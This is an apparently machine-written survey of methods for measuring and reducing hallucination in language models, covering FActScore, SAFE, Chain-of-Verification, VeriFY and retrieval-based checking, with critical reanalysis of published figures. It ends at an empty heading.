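# Verification and self-correction pipelines for reducing hallucination in language models

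## Scoring an answer claim by claim: FActScore and SAFE

Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so what they write is not always true. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. Some researchers define the term differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input, and treats error about the world as a separate problem.

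Verification and self-correction pipelines try to catch hallucinations after a model has drafted an answer. Most run a version of the same loop. They split the draft into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be checked separately. A verifier, which may be another language model or an ordinary program, then judges whether each claim has support. Finally, a model deletes or rewrites the claims that fail.

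The verifier can draw on a model's own memory, meaning whatever training left in it, or on external feedback, such as search results, reference documents, the output of running code, or a person. Using memory takes fewer resources, but a model that got a date wrong while drafting may well get it wrong again while checking.

Testing whether such a pipeline helps requires a way to count hallucinations in a long answer. The two best-known methods, FActScore and SAFE, split the answer into claims and check each one, as the pipeline does, but then report a score instead of correcting the answer.

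### FActScore

Long answers are hard to mark right or wrong as a whole, and single sentences are not much easier. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Their score therefore takes the atomic claim as its unit. It measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. For an answer y, with atomic claims A(y) and knowledge source C:

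f(y) = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) / (number of claims in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers.

For example, one sentence in a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia says she appeared in three television shows, and decomposition splits it into eight claims. Wikipedia supports four of them: that she has appeared in various TV shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and that the letters stand for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party. It does not support her appearing in *Wansapanataym Presents* or in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The other two claims, that each of those is a TV show, were labeled "irrelevant" because they only elaborate on the unsupported appearances. With four of eight claims supported, the sentence scores 50%.

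The irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Without them, the sentence would score 67%. Excluding irrelevant claims would also raise the overall score of PerplexityAI, a search engine built on a language model, from 71.5% to roughly 85%, based on the label shares that Min and colleagues report. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person in question.

In the main experiment, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across regions and levels of fame, and asked three systems for a biography of each. Human annotators corrected a machine's attempt to split the text into claims, and a separate group labelled every claim against English Wikipedia. Where two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. PerplexityAI's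 score is surprisingly low, since it could in principle have copied the right Wikipedia page and scored 100%. Its citations didn't help identify which sentences were supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences had one, compared with 37.6% of unsupported sentences.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even with search. Precision also dropped towards the end of a biography, probably because early sentences contain well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, and because one error leads to another.

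These systems are long out of date, but the method is still used, with the same assumptions. It assumes that whether a claim is supported is not debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. Even there, an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. They searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about obscure people and found support for three.

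A bigger problem is that FActScore doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. It averages only over the prompts the model answers, and a short, cautious answer can score higher than a full one. Figures from OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* show how much this can matter, though they come from SimpleQA, a test with short answers. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. On only the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores about 46% and o4-mini 24%, although o4-mini gave slightly more right answers. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims per answer with the score, which seems like the minimum.

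### How good is the automatic estimate?

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automated estimator. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic claims. For each claim, a retriever fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model is given the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". One variant omits the passages, so the model relies on memory. Another adds a likelihood test, which masks each word of the claim in turn and measures how likely a model that draws on a text corpus is to predict the missing word. This variant accepts a claim only if it passes both the True-or-False check and the likelihood test.

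The scores came out as follows, in percent:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, with passages and likelihood test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

The paper claims an error rate under 2%, which holds for the total score only if one picks the best variant for each system under test. The LLaMA variant is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT, and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The variant using ChatGPT with passages is off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI but by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two. Someone scoring a new model has no human labels to guide the choice, so Min and colleagues advise running both variants.

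The estimates in the memory row are much worse. Without passages, ChatGPT gave InstructGPT nearly twice the score that human annotators did, and it ranked PerplexityAI last when they had ranked it first. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) similarly reports that language models judging without outside evidence systematically accept too many wrong answers and make up reasons for doing so.

The 2% figure has another limitation for anyone who wants to correct text and not just grade it, because wrong verdicts on individual claims can cancel out in the total. A verifier that accepts 50 false claims and rejects 50 true ones gets the overall score exactly right, but a pipeline acting on its verdicts would keep the 50 false claims and delete the 50 true ones.

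Min and colleagues also measured single verdicts using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of rejected claims that really lack support and the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects. ChatGPT with passages scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. The LLaMA variant scored lower, at 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3, even though its totals were closer on the first two. ChatGPT judging from memory scored 40.0 on InstructGPT's biographies, where rejecting every claim would have scored 71.4.

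Retrieval caused most of the errors in the better variant, ChatGPT with retrieved passages. Of 30 mistaken verdicts, 70% occurred because the passages held no direct evidence for or against the claim. For example, confirming that an actor was *not* in a film may require reading the whole page. In another 17%, an irrelevant passage misled the model.

Good verdicts do not guarantee good corrections. In a side experiment, Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit sentences and compared the words it added with those in human edits. On InstructGPT's text, the overlap was 8.5 out of 100 with no help and 21.8 with retrieved passages. Adding the human annotators' verdict on each claim raised it to 30.4. This measure is harsh because a good correction can use different words, but the verdicts clearly helped, though they clearly were not enough to fix the text.

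The estimator made grading cheap. Min and colleagues ran it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to grade by hand. Within months, other researchers had adopted the score, including those who developed Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model generates questions to check its own draft.

### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, in 2024. It uses web search instead of Wikipedia and penalizes answers that say too little. They also introduced LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. Half the prompts ask about concepts and half about particular objects, as in "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?".

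SAFE works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so that "she won it twice" names the woman and the prize.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt, where FActScore would count them against the answer.
4. For each remaining claim it writes a search query, reads the results, and can write further queries in light of what came back.
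5. It judges whether the results support the claim.

The original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5 for the language tasks and Google for search, as Bang and colleagues describe. Web search covers far more than one encyclopedia and stays current, but its results change over time, so scores from different months are not strictly comparable.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, reran SAFE's procedure with a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Their counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The agreement is good, but it is weaker for unsupported claims, which are the ones a correction pipeline has to find.

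To bring in factual recall, meaning how much of what an answer should contain it does contain, SAFE's companion metric sets a target of K supported claims. With S supported and N unsupported claims:

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Take an answer with 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported ones and K = 64. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80. Recall is 40/64, or 0.625. F1@64 comes to 0.70. (Huang and Chen print the recall formula with *all* claims on top. On that version the same answer would score 0.79, and inventing things would raise recall, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.)

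The F1@K score depends heavily on the choice of K. Bang and colleagues cite original scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64 because its answers contained fewer claims.

The term "recall" is also used loosely here, because the metric counts supported claims whether or not they are the ones a reader needs. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never mentions how she came back into the line of succession and became queen. Its recall would still be 1 if it contained enough other true statements about her.

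Bang and colleagues tested a similar pipeline of their own, which uses Wikipedia as its source and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B as its verifier. On 500 claims, its verdicts matched human ones 76.8% of the time. In 15.4% of cases, the retriever missed evidence that annotators could find in Wikipedia. Roughly one wrong verdict in four is tolerable in an average over thousands of claims, if the errors go both ways, but it is a high error rate for a pipeline that deletes text.

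### What goes wrong in decomposition

Scoring claim by claim assumes that an answer is the sum of its claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists the requirements an atomic claim must meet for this to work: it cannot be divided further, it keeps the meaning of the original, it can be checked, and its truth does not depend on the surrounding text. Decompositions often fail to meet these requirements. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several decomposition methods to the same biographies and found that FActScore changed with the method. It recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, since the decomposition must have introduced the error. Doing so raised the score in most cases. Splitting too little also causes errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*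 (2026) found that verifiers accepted entire compound claims on evidence for only part of them.

When claims are checked without their context, an answer that merges two people can get a perfect score. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man in American football. A Wikipedia page supports each claim, so the FActScore is 100% even though no such person existed. Chiang and Lee's revised metric groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against a single person's page. On human labels, this lowered Llama-13b-chat's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and placed it below Tulu, reversing their order under FActScore.

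The easiest way to cheat on these metrics is to pad an answer with trivial claims. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as "he is a person". Its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%, and its precision under SAFE from 61.7% to 84.8%. GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little biographical knowledge, reached a FActScore of 82.2% in the same way. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because trivial claims count towards K like any others.

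Their fix, also called CORE, runs between decomposition and checking. It picks a subset of claims in which none implies another, and gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from platitudes such as "this person exists". With the filter on, the FActScore of the padded Mistral biographies fell to 36.2%, while that of ordinary ones fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%. GPT-2 fell to 0.68%. The weakness to padding matters more once developers train on the score, as Huang and Chen did when they rewarded a model for answers above 0.75 on F1@100. The filter does not account for which claims matter to the reader. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) addresses this by making the evaluation sensitive to each claim's importance.

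The hardest case is a text that misleads even though every claim in it is true, about the right person and worth saying. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces 1,303 test cases of this kind, built from summaries of books and TV episodes. A model split each summary into events, shuffled them, and wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. If a man was violent before a break-up, the shuffled version can make his violence look like a response to what his girlfriend did afterwards.

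Zheng and colleagues then measured how often a scoring method rates the honest summary above the shuffled one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, got 50.45%. The same model got 64.23% when it judged the text as a whole, so here splitting the text into claims lost information that the verifier could have used. Their replacement, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the claims, and beat the earlier claim-level methods by over 8%.

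Claims can convey a falsehood through what is left out as well as through their order, so omission is a risk for any pipeline that deletes text. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between several language models, found that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the surviving facts misleading, even when there are plenty of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atoms, and describes the evidence on whether decomposition helps verifiers as mixed.

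### Claim-level scores in 2025 and 2026

Despite these limitations, people still use the scores, and they are probably still the best available way to compare models. HalluLens includes a long-answer test, LongWiki, with 250 new prompts per run. LongWiki's prompt for extracting claims comes from VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that keeps only verifiable claims. GPT-4o ranked first on LongWiki, with a precision of 71.0% and an F1@32 of 75.8.

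Laboratories use claim-level scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, gives the share of claims that are wrong rather than the share that are right. The figures below, in percent, come from two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and include the older model o3 for comparison.

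| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| o3, browsing on | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| o3, browsing off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Models still struggle to recall biographies from memory, and o3 made four times as many errors on them without the web. Error rates on LongFact are already close to zero. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, quoting *Nature*, notes that the older GPT-4o had an offline error rate of 1.1% on the prompts about objects, slightly better than gpt-5-thinking. Differences that small are hard to interpret. If the grader were wrong about as often as the HalluLens pipeline, its mistakes would obscure a true error rate of 1%.

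Real use looks harder than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic* reports that in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, against 12.7% for o3. The chart also usefully gives the number of correct claims per response. The faster model gpt-5-main had a lower error rate than its predecessor GPT-4o, 9.6% against 12.9%, but it also made fewer correct claims, 5.9 per response against 6.8. Some of the apparent gain in factual precision may come from the model making fewer claims.

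## Chain-of-Verification: a model questions its own draft

In Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, a language model writes a draft, asks questions about it, answers them from memory and revises the draft. Unlike FActScore and SAFE, it uses no outside source. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, first posted in September 2023. The hope is that a model that gets a fact wrong in the middle of a long answer will get it right when asked about that fact alone. The method may still seem unlikely to work, given how many false claims ChatGPT accepted when it judged from memory.

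Their example starts with a request to name some politicians born in New York, which ChatGPT got wrong. CoVe handles it in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft, listing Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. Given the request and the draft, it writes check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers them: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
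4. Given the draft, the questions and the answers, it writes a new list. Clinton and Bloomberg are gone, Trump stays, and the list now includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

### What each prompt can see

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the check questions in response to a single prompt that contains the draft. The two-step version uses one prompt to write the questions and another, containing only the questions, to answer them. The factored version answers each question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the other questions and answers. Factor+revise does the same, then adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the question and answer with the draft and flags any conflict for the final rewrite.

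Hiding the draft matters because a language model chooses each word based on everything in its prompt. If the prompt includes a list of "politicians born in New York" before the question about Clinton's birthplace, "New York" becomes a more likely answer. Without the list, the answer depends more on what the model learned about Clinton in training.

The tests used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta with no training in following instructions, so the prompts included worked examples. There were four tasks:

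- 56 questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", each with about 600 right answers
- 55 harder list questions built from Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam, with about eight right answers each
- 418 factual questions from MultiSpanQA, which have several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when
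- the FActScore biographies, graded by the LLaMA version of the automatic estimator

| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wikipedia categories, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

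Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint version. Also separating the questions from each other made no clear difference, since the two-step version did better on one list task and the factored version did barely better on the other.

The wording of the check questions matters for a similar reason. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim in the prompt, and Dhuliawala and colleagues saw ChatGPT tend to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. In the joint version, where the draft was already visible, both kinds of question scored 0.15. But a gap of 0.03 on 55 questions is weak evidence. Min and colleagues found the reverse for their estimator, where asking "True or False?" worked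 better than generating a question and comparing answers because they had little control over which questions the model generated.

### How much correct content is lost

On Wikidata, precision rose mostly because the model deleted entries rather than fixing them. The two-step version cut wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also cut correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. "More than doubles the precision" is true but makes the result sound better than it is, because the remaining answers average about one name, and that name is wrong nearly two times out of three.

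The losses look smaller on the Wikipedia categories, where the factored version kept 0.52 of 0.55 correct entries and cut wrong ones from 4.05 to 1.52. However, the published counts for this task give a precision of 0.25 for the factored version and 0.49 for two-step, while the published precisions are 0.22 and 0.21, so at least one number in each row is probably wrong.

With factor+revise, the average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the FActScore shows that, roughly, supported claims fell from 9.3 to 8.8 and unsupported ones from 7.3 to 3.5. Halving the unsupported claims is worth losing about one supported claim in twenty. The comparison step seems to explain why so few supported claims were lost, because the plain factored version kept only about 7.5.

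The MultiSpanQA results are the best evidence that CoVe can do more than delete errors from a draft. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Recall also rose, from 0.38 to 0.46, which means the revised answers included correct ones that the drafts had missed.

A method can easily beat CoVe's precision by deleting more claims. Dhuliawala and colleagues also ran SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from a model and removes sentences that the other samples don't support. On biographies drafted by GPT-3, CoVe scored 68.6 and left 9.0 claims per biography, while SelfCheckGPT's strictest setting scored 76.5 and left 3.0.

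Even a small deletion can remove correct information along with an error. In another example from the paper, the question is what caused the Mexican–American War. The draft mentions the US annexation of Texas, adds that Mexico still considered Texas its own territory, and dates the Texan secession to 1835. The answer to a check question gives 1836 for the secession, so the model drops the whole clause, including the true statement about Mexico's claim. The final answer no longer has the wrong date, but it has lost most of its explanation of the war.

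### Two comparisons that flatter the method

Dhuliawala and colleagues stress that CoVe scored higher than PerplexityAI, 71.4 to 61.6, even though PerplexityAI could search the web. But both scores are automatic estimates. Human annotators gave PerplexityAI 71.5, and the CoVe paper has no human grades for CoVe's biographies. The automatic estimates were much closer to the human grades for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so they may well be accurate for CoVe's Llama model too. If so, CoVe's 71.4 is about level with PerplexityAI's human score.

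PerplexityAI also wrote far more, with 40.8 claims per biography. At 71.5% precision, about 29 of those claims were supported, compared with 9 for CoVe. It still did better on the least-known people, about whom a model has learned little. CoVe cannot help much with facts the model never learned, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in fields such as engineering the method may confirm wrong answers.

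Dhuliawala and colleagues use the other comparison to explain why CoVe works. On Wikidata, about 17% of the entries in Llama's lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. They infer that a model can often recognize its own errors if asked about each fact separately. But these tasks are not equally hard. Listing politicians born in Boston requires searching memory for people who meet a condition, while answering "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" requires recalling one fact about a named person. A fairer test would compare how accurately the model gives the same fact, such as a person's birthplace, when writing a biography and when asked for it alone.

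The 70% figure is more useful as an estimate of the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier erred equally often on correct and incorrect entries, it would wrongly reject about 30% of the correct ones, close to the 36% that the two-step version lost.

### What it costs

In the worst case, factor+revise needs 1 + s + 2f prompts for a draft with s sentences and f facts: one for the draft, one per sentence to plan the questions, and two per fact to answer its question and act on the result. A biography with 6 sentences and 16 facts would take 1 + 6 + 32 = 39 prompts instead of one. By the paper's formulas, SelfCheckGPT would need 29 for the same text, and ChatProtect, which looks for self-contradictions, would need 55. The check questions can run in parallel, so the user doesn't wait 39 times as long, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

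### A retest on newer models

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, ran the factored version on eight newer models, as a baseline for a method of their own. Their six benchmarks cover mathematics, science and common sense, and the models wrote two to four check questions per answer. Averaging the benchmarks equally gives these accuracies, in percent:

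| Model | First answer | After CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| Llama 8B | 27.9 | 24.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 55.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.3 | 61.9 |

CoVe helped three models and hurt five. The gains came mostly from competition mathematics, where Qwen 32B's score rose from 40.0 to 72.5 on one benchmark. On the commonsense questions, which are probably the closest to factual recall, CoVe helped one model, hurt five and made no difference to two. Each benchmark had at most 100 problems, so a change of a point or two means little.

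This is a harsh test for CoVe, which Dhuliawala and colleagues designed for facts. A question about one step of a calculation may make little sense when the model can't see the other steps, and models often fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback. A retest on factual questions with current models would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one.

### Training a model to check itself

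CoVe uses only prompts and leaves the model unchanged. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained models to check their own factual answers and decline to answer when the check fails. Their method, VeriFY, starts from the training questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers.

The smaller model first answers each question. A larger model then writes a check question, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something that would follow if the answer were true. The smaller model answers the check question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again with the check in view. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the training example ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with a refusal. Altinisik and colleagues kept only the examples where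 the first answer was right and the two answers were judged to agree, or where it was wrong and they were judged to disagree.

In one VeriFY training example, the question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and the model answers Eisenhower. For the check question, which leader held office in the year the strip began, the model correctly answers Truman. Because the two answers conflict, the example ends with the model saying that it doesn't have sufficient knowledge. CoVe could have replaced Eisenhower with Truman, whereas VeriFY teaches the model to abstain even when the check produced the right answer.

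These examples contain false statements, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY therefore leaves the false parts out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If the example consists of stages s₁ to s_K, and H_j is 1 when stage j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, the loss is:

L = −Σ log p(s_j | question, earlier stages), summed over the stages with H_j = 0

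The false stages stay in the context, so the model learns to react to a wrong answer without learning to produce it. Altinisik and colleagues call this minimal masking. A stricter variant also masks everything before the last false stage.

After training, the model writes the whole check in a single response, which takes much less compute than running dozens of prompts. But the first answer is then in the model's context during the check, as in the joint version of CoVe.

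The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, as percentages of all questions. "Refusal training" means teaching the model to decline the questions it previously got wrong. "Sample agreement" means sampling several answers and declining if fewer than half match the first.

| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
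| TriviaQA, VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| TriviaQA, refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| TriviaQA, sample agreement | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| HotpotQA, original model | 37.0 | 46.7 | 16.3 |
| HotpotQA, VeriFY | 30.2 | 23.7 | 46.1 |

On TriviaQA, VeriFY removed about 4.6 wrong answers for every right answer it lost. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. On HotpotQA, which has harder questions and was not used in training, the ratio was 3.4, and the model declined to answer nearly half the questions. Llama-3.1-8B made fewer errors to begin with, and its ratio on TriviaQA was much worse, at roughly one to one. Its wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 10.1% and its right answers from 79.9% to 75.0%.

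Sample agreement did nearly as well as VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B without any training, but it failed badly on some smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B's right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%, apparently because the model was bad at judging whether two answers agreed. With VeriFY, they fell only to 50.0%.

VeriFY seems to teach a model things specific to its own family. When Gemma-2-9B was trained on examples generated by a Qwen model, it declined only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions, instead of 16.0%. That makes sense if the training teaches a model which of its own answers are unreliable.

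Altinisik and colleagues did not compare VeriFY with CoVe, and they tested it only on short factual questions. Their results also need independent replication, because similar methods have fared badly when others tried to reproduce them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five other ways of training models to be more factual, including Huang and Chen's, and none reproduced in full. On a common set of tests, none significantly improved on the same model without that training, with two exceptions on long answers. One method's published model scored higher because it declined most of the questions and the metric ignored those. This problem is less likely to affect VeriFY's results, because Altinisik and colleagues report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

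## Checking and rewriting claims with search and reference documents

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, so tool-assisted pipelines check its claims against external sources. For each claim, a search tool retrieves passages from the web or a fixed set of documents, using either the claim itself or a query that a model writes from it. A verifier then decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or do neither. A model rewrites the refuted claims, and the verifier checks the new answer.

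The designs below differ in how they handle unverifiable claims. Keeping these claims leaves hallucinations in the answer, while deleting them removes true statements that the sources don't cover.

### Early designs

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) used the language model PaLM to write questions about a draft, searched Google for each one, and compared the best passage with the draft. PaLM edited the draft only where the two disagreed. RARR added a measure of how much of the original is lost in editing. On PaLM's answers to factual questions, the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence rose from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the answers kept their original intent. An older editor, EFEC, raised the share to 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16% of the answers, often because it cut an answer down to one sentence.

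*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses a different tool for each kind of task, such as Google for general facts, Google Scholar for citations and Python for arithmetic. It flags errors but doesn't rewrite the answer. GPT-4 identified correct citations with an F1 of 95.2 using Google Scholar, compared with 36.7 from memory. On general knowledge, search raised its F1 only from 86.6 to 89.1. When the weaker ChatGPT was the verifier, search lowered F1 from 84.9 to 81.3, mainly because ChatGPT misread the evidence, in one case concluding that fortune cookies were not invented in the United States because a man in San Francisco had invented them.

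In *CRITIC*, the model uses search results to critique its answer, then revises the answer. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) report that this raised ChatGPT's F1, here the word overlap with a reference answer, by an average of 7.7 points on three sets of questions. Without search, the gain was 2.3 points. When they used the known answers to make sure that ChatGPT revised only wrong ones, the gain was 12.4 points, so revising answers that were already right reduced the gain by nearly five points.

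### A cardiology pipeline, checked by hand

Most studies of these pipelines treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) instead manually checked every claim their verifier refuted in its first pass.

Masimov and colleagues wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for specific facts. GPT-5.4 drafted the answers without seeing the guidelines, so that errors would occur naturally, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked them. The team ran every question three times with each of four retrieval set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers.

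One error from the study shows how a claim passes through the five stages. It concerns atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of fast beats in the heart's upper chambers that an implanted device records. The guideline sets the threshold for these episodes at 170 beats per minute.

1. **Generation.** GPT-5.4 writes six or seven sentences from memory and gives the threshold as 175.
2. **Decomposition.** GPT-4.1-mini isolates the claim about the threshold. It labels it a guideline fact, as opposed to a fact about the patient, which no guideline could confirm.
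3. **Retrieval.** The system fetches the five guideline passages closest in meaning to the claim.
4. **Verification.** GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with the passages. It should answer "refuted", but it accepts the claim.
5. **Correction.** GPT-5.4 gets up to three attempts to rewrite refuted claims. It has no reason to change this one.

The same error got past the verifier in two different answers.

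The verifier refuted 606 claims in its first pass, counting a claim again each time it came up in another run or retrieval set-up. Masimov and colleagues sorted them as follows:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Deviation: correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guideline | 50 | 8% |
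| Version mismatch: follows another edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Counting every refuted claim as a hallucination would give about twice the real number. Most of the true hallucinations were close to what the guideline says. Of 59 distinct ones, 25 got a number wrong and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, while only six cited the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

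Better retrieval helped a little. In the simplest set-up, 44.7% of refuted claims were true hallucinations. Storing each recommendation as a separate passage and searching only the relevant section of the right guideline raised this precision to 50.6%, and raised the number of distinct hallucinations caught over three runs from 42 to 47. But this filter relied on knowing which section each question came from, which a real user may not know.

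A single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Some of the apparent misses may not be verifier errors, since each run seems to have started from a new draft that may not have contained the hallucination. But the 59 include only errors that the verifier flagged at least once, so its recall over all errors could be lower.

### Did the pipeline cut errors tenfold?

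Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold and left genuine errors in 1.7% of answers. This is surprising because the verifier misses most errors in a single run.

The tenfold figure compares 284 *claims* before correction with 32 *answers* after it. Those 32 answers, 1.7% of 1,920, contained 49 genuine errors. If claims are counted both before and after, the reduction is from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

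Both counts also leave out errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, the study's clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five errors. After weighting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues put the miss rate at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across 14,274 accepted claims, that makes about 452 errors, more than the verifier caught. If rewriting left those errors alone, the totals are roughly:

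before correction: 284 + 452 = 736

after correction: 49 + 452 = 501

The pipeline probably removed about a third of the errors, not nine-tenths. The ends of the confidence interval give reductions of 19% and 62%. This estimate is rough because it relies on five errors and one clinician, but it fits the low recall of 39% (284 of 736 errors). The 1.7% figure is therefore not the share of final answers with an error. If the 452 missed errors were all in different answers, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

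### Errors that correction adds

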